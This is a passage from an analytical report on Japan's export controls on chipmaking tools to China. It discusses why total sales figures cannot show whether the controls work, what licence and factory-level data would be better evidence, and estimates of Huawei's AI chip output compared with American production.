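The committee gave each toolmaker summaries of its findings and recommendations, and included their comments where it thought appropriate. It quoted two executives to argue that the industry can manage without growth in China. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, had said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else" after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had made a similar point about customers moving their investment.

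Japan's exports in 2025 partly support this argument, since sales to the rest of Asia grew by more than sales to China fell. But the argument applies to the industry as a whole. A company that sells mainly simpler tools could lose Chinese orders without winning orders from a new factory in Taiwan or the United States.

### Why total sales cannot show whether the controls work

Japan's controls cover only particular tools, which probably account for a minority of sales, so total sales to China can rise even if the controls stop every sale they cover. For example, suppose China buys 1,500 billion yen of Japanese equipment in a year, including 150 billion yen of listed tools. If METI then refused every licence application for those tools while Chinese factories bought 60 percent more unlisted equipment, total sales would rise by 44 percent, to 2,160 billion yen.

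Sales can fall because Chinese factories have already stockpiled equipment or switched to local suppliers, even if METI approves every application. A fall in total sales would then look like evidence that the controls worked, even though they had blocked no sales.

Even sales of listed tools would be an incomplete measure of the controls' success, because METI may intend sales for civilian use to continue, while the United States could count the same sales as a failure.

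### What would be better evidence?

The most useful data would be the number and value of licence applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals for each listed tool, broken down by destination and type of factory. Withdrawals would matter because a company may give up after informal advice. METI does not appear to publish these figures.

Sales data by model would allow a better test of the controls' effect. Researchers could compare sales to China of newly listed tools with those of similar unlisted tools, before and after a control began, and check whether sales of the listed tools also fell in South Korea or Taiwan. If sales fell only for listed tools and only in China, that would suggest the controls were the cause. Customs codes are too broad for this test because they do not distinguish tools by the thresholds in METI's list.

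Counts of working machines at individual factories would show the effect on production. If every advanced wafer has to pass through a certain type of etching machine, the number of those machines limits how many wafers the factory can process. The count would need to include second-hand machines and exclude those that have stopped working for lack of parts. The committee's customer data come closest, but they measure revenue rather than machines, and a customer may own several factories.

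Estimates of China's chip output give a rough idea of the combined effect of all the controls. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while press reports suggested the equivalent of 250,000 of the most powerful model, the 910C. Another analysis, also cited by the committee, put 910C production at 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory remained scarce. The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025.

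Even the highest estimate for Huawei is a small fraction of the American figure, which supports the committee's view that American, Dutch and Japanese controls have together slowed advanced production. Japan's contribution is much harder to determine because Chinese factories also lack EUV lithography machines, which the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them. The lack of those machines alone would limit their output of advanced chips.
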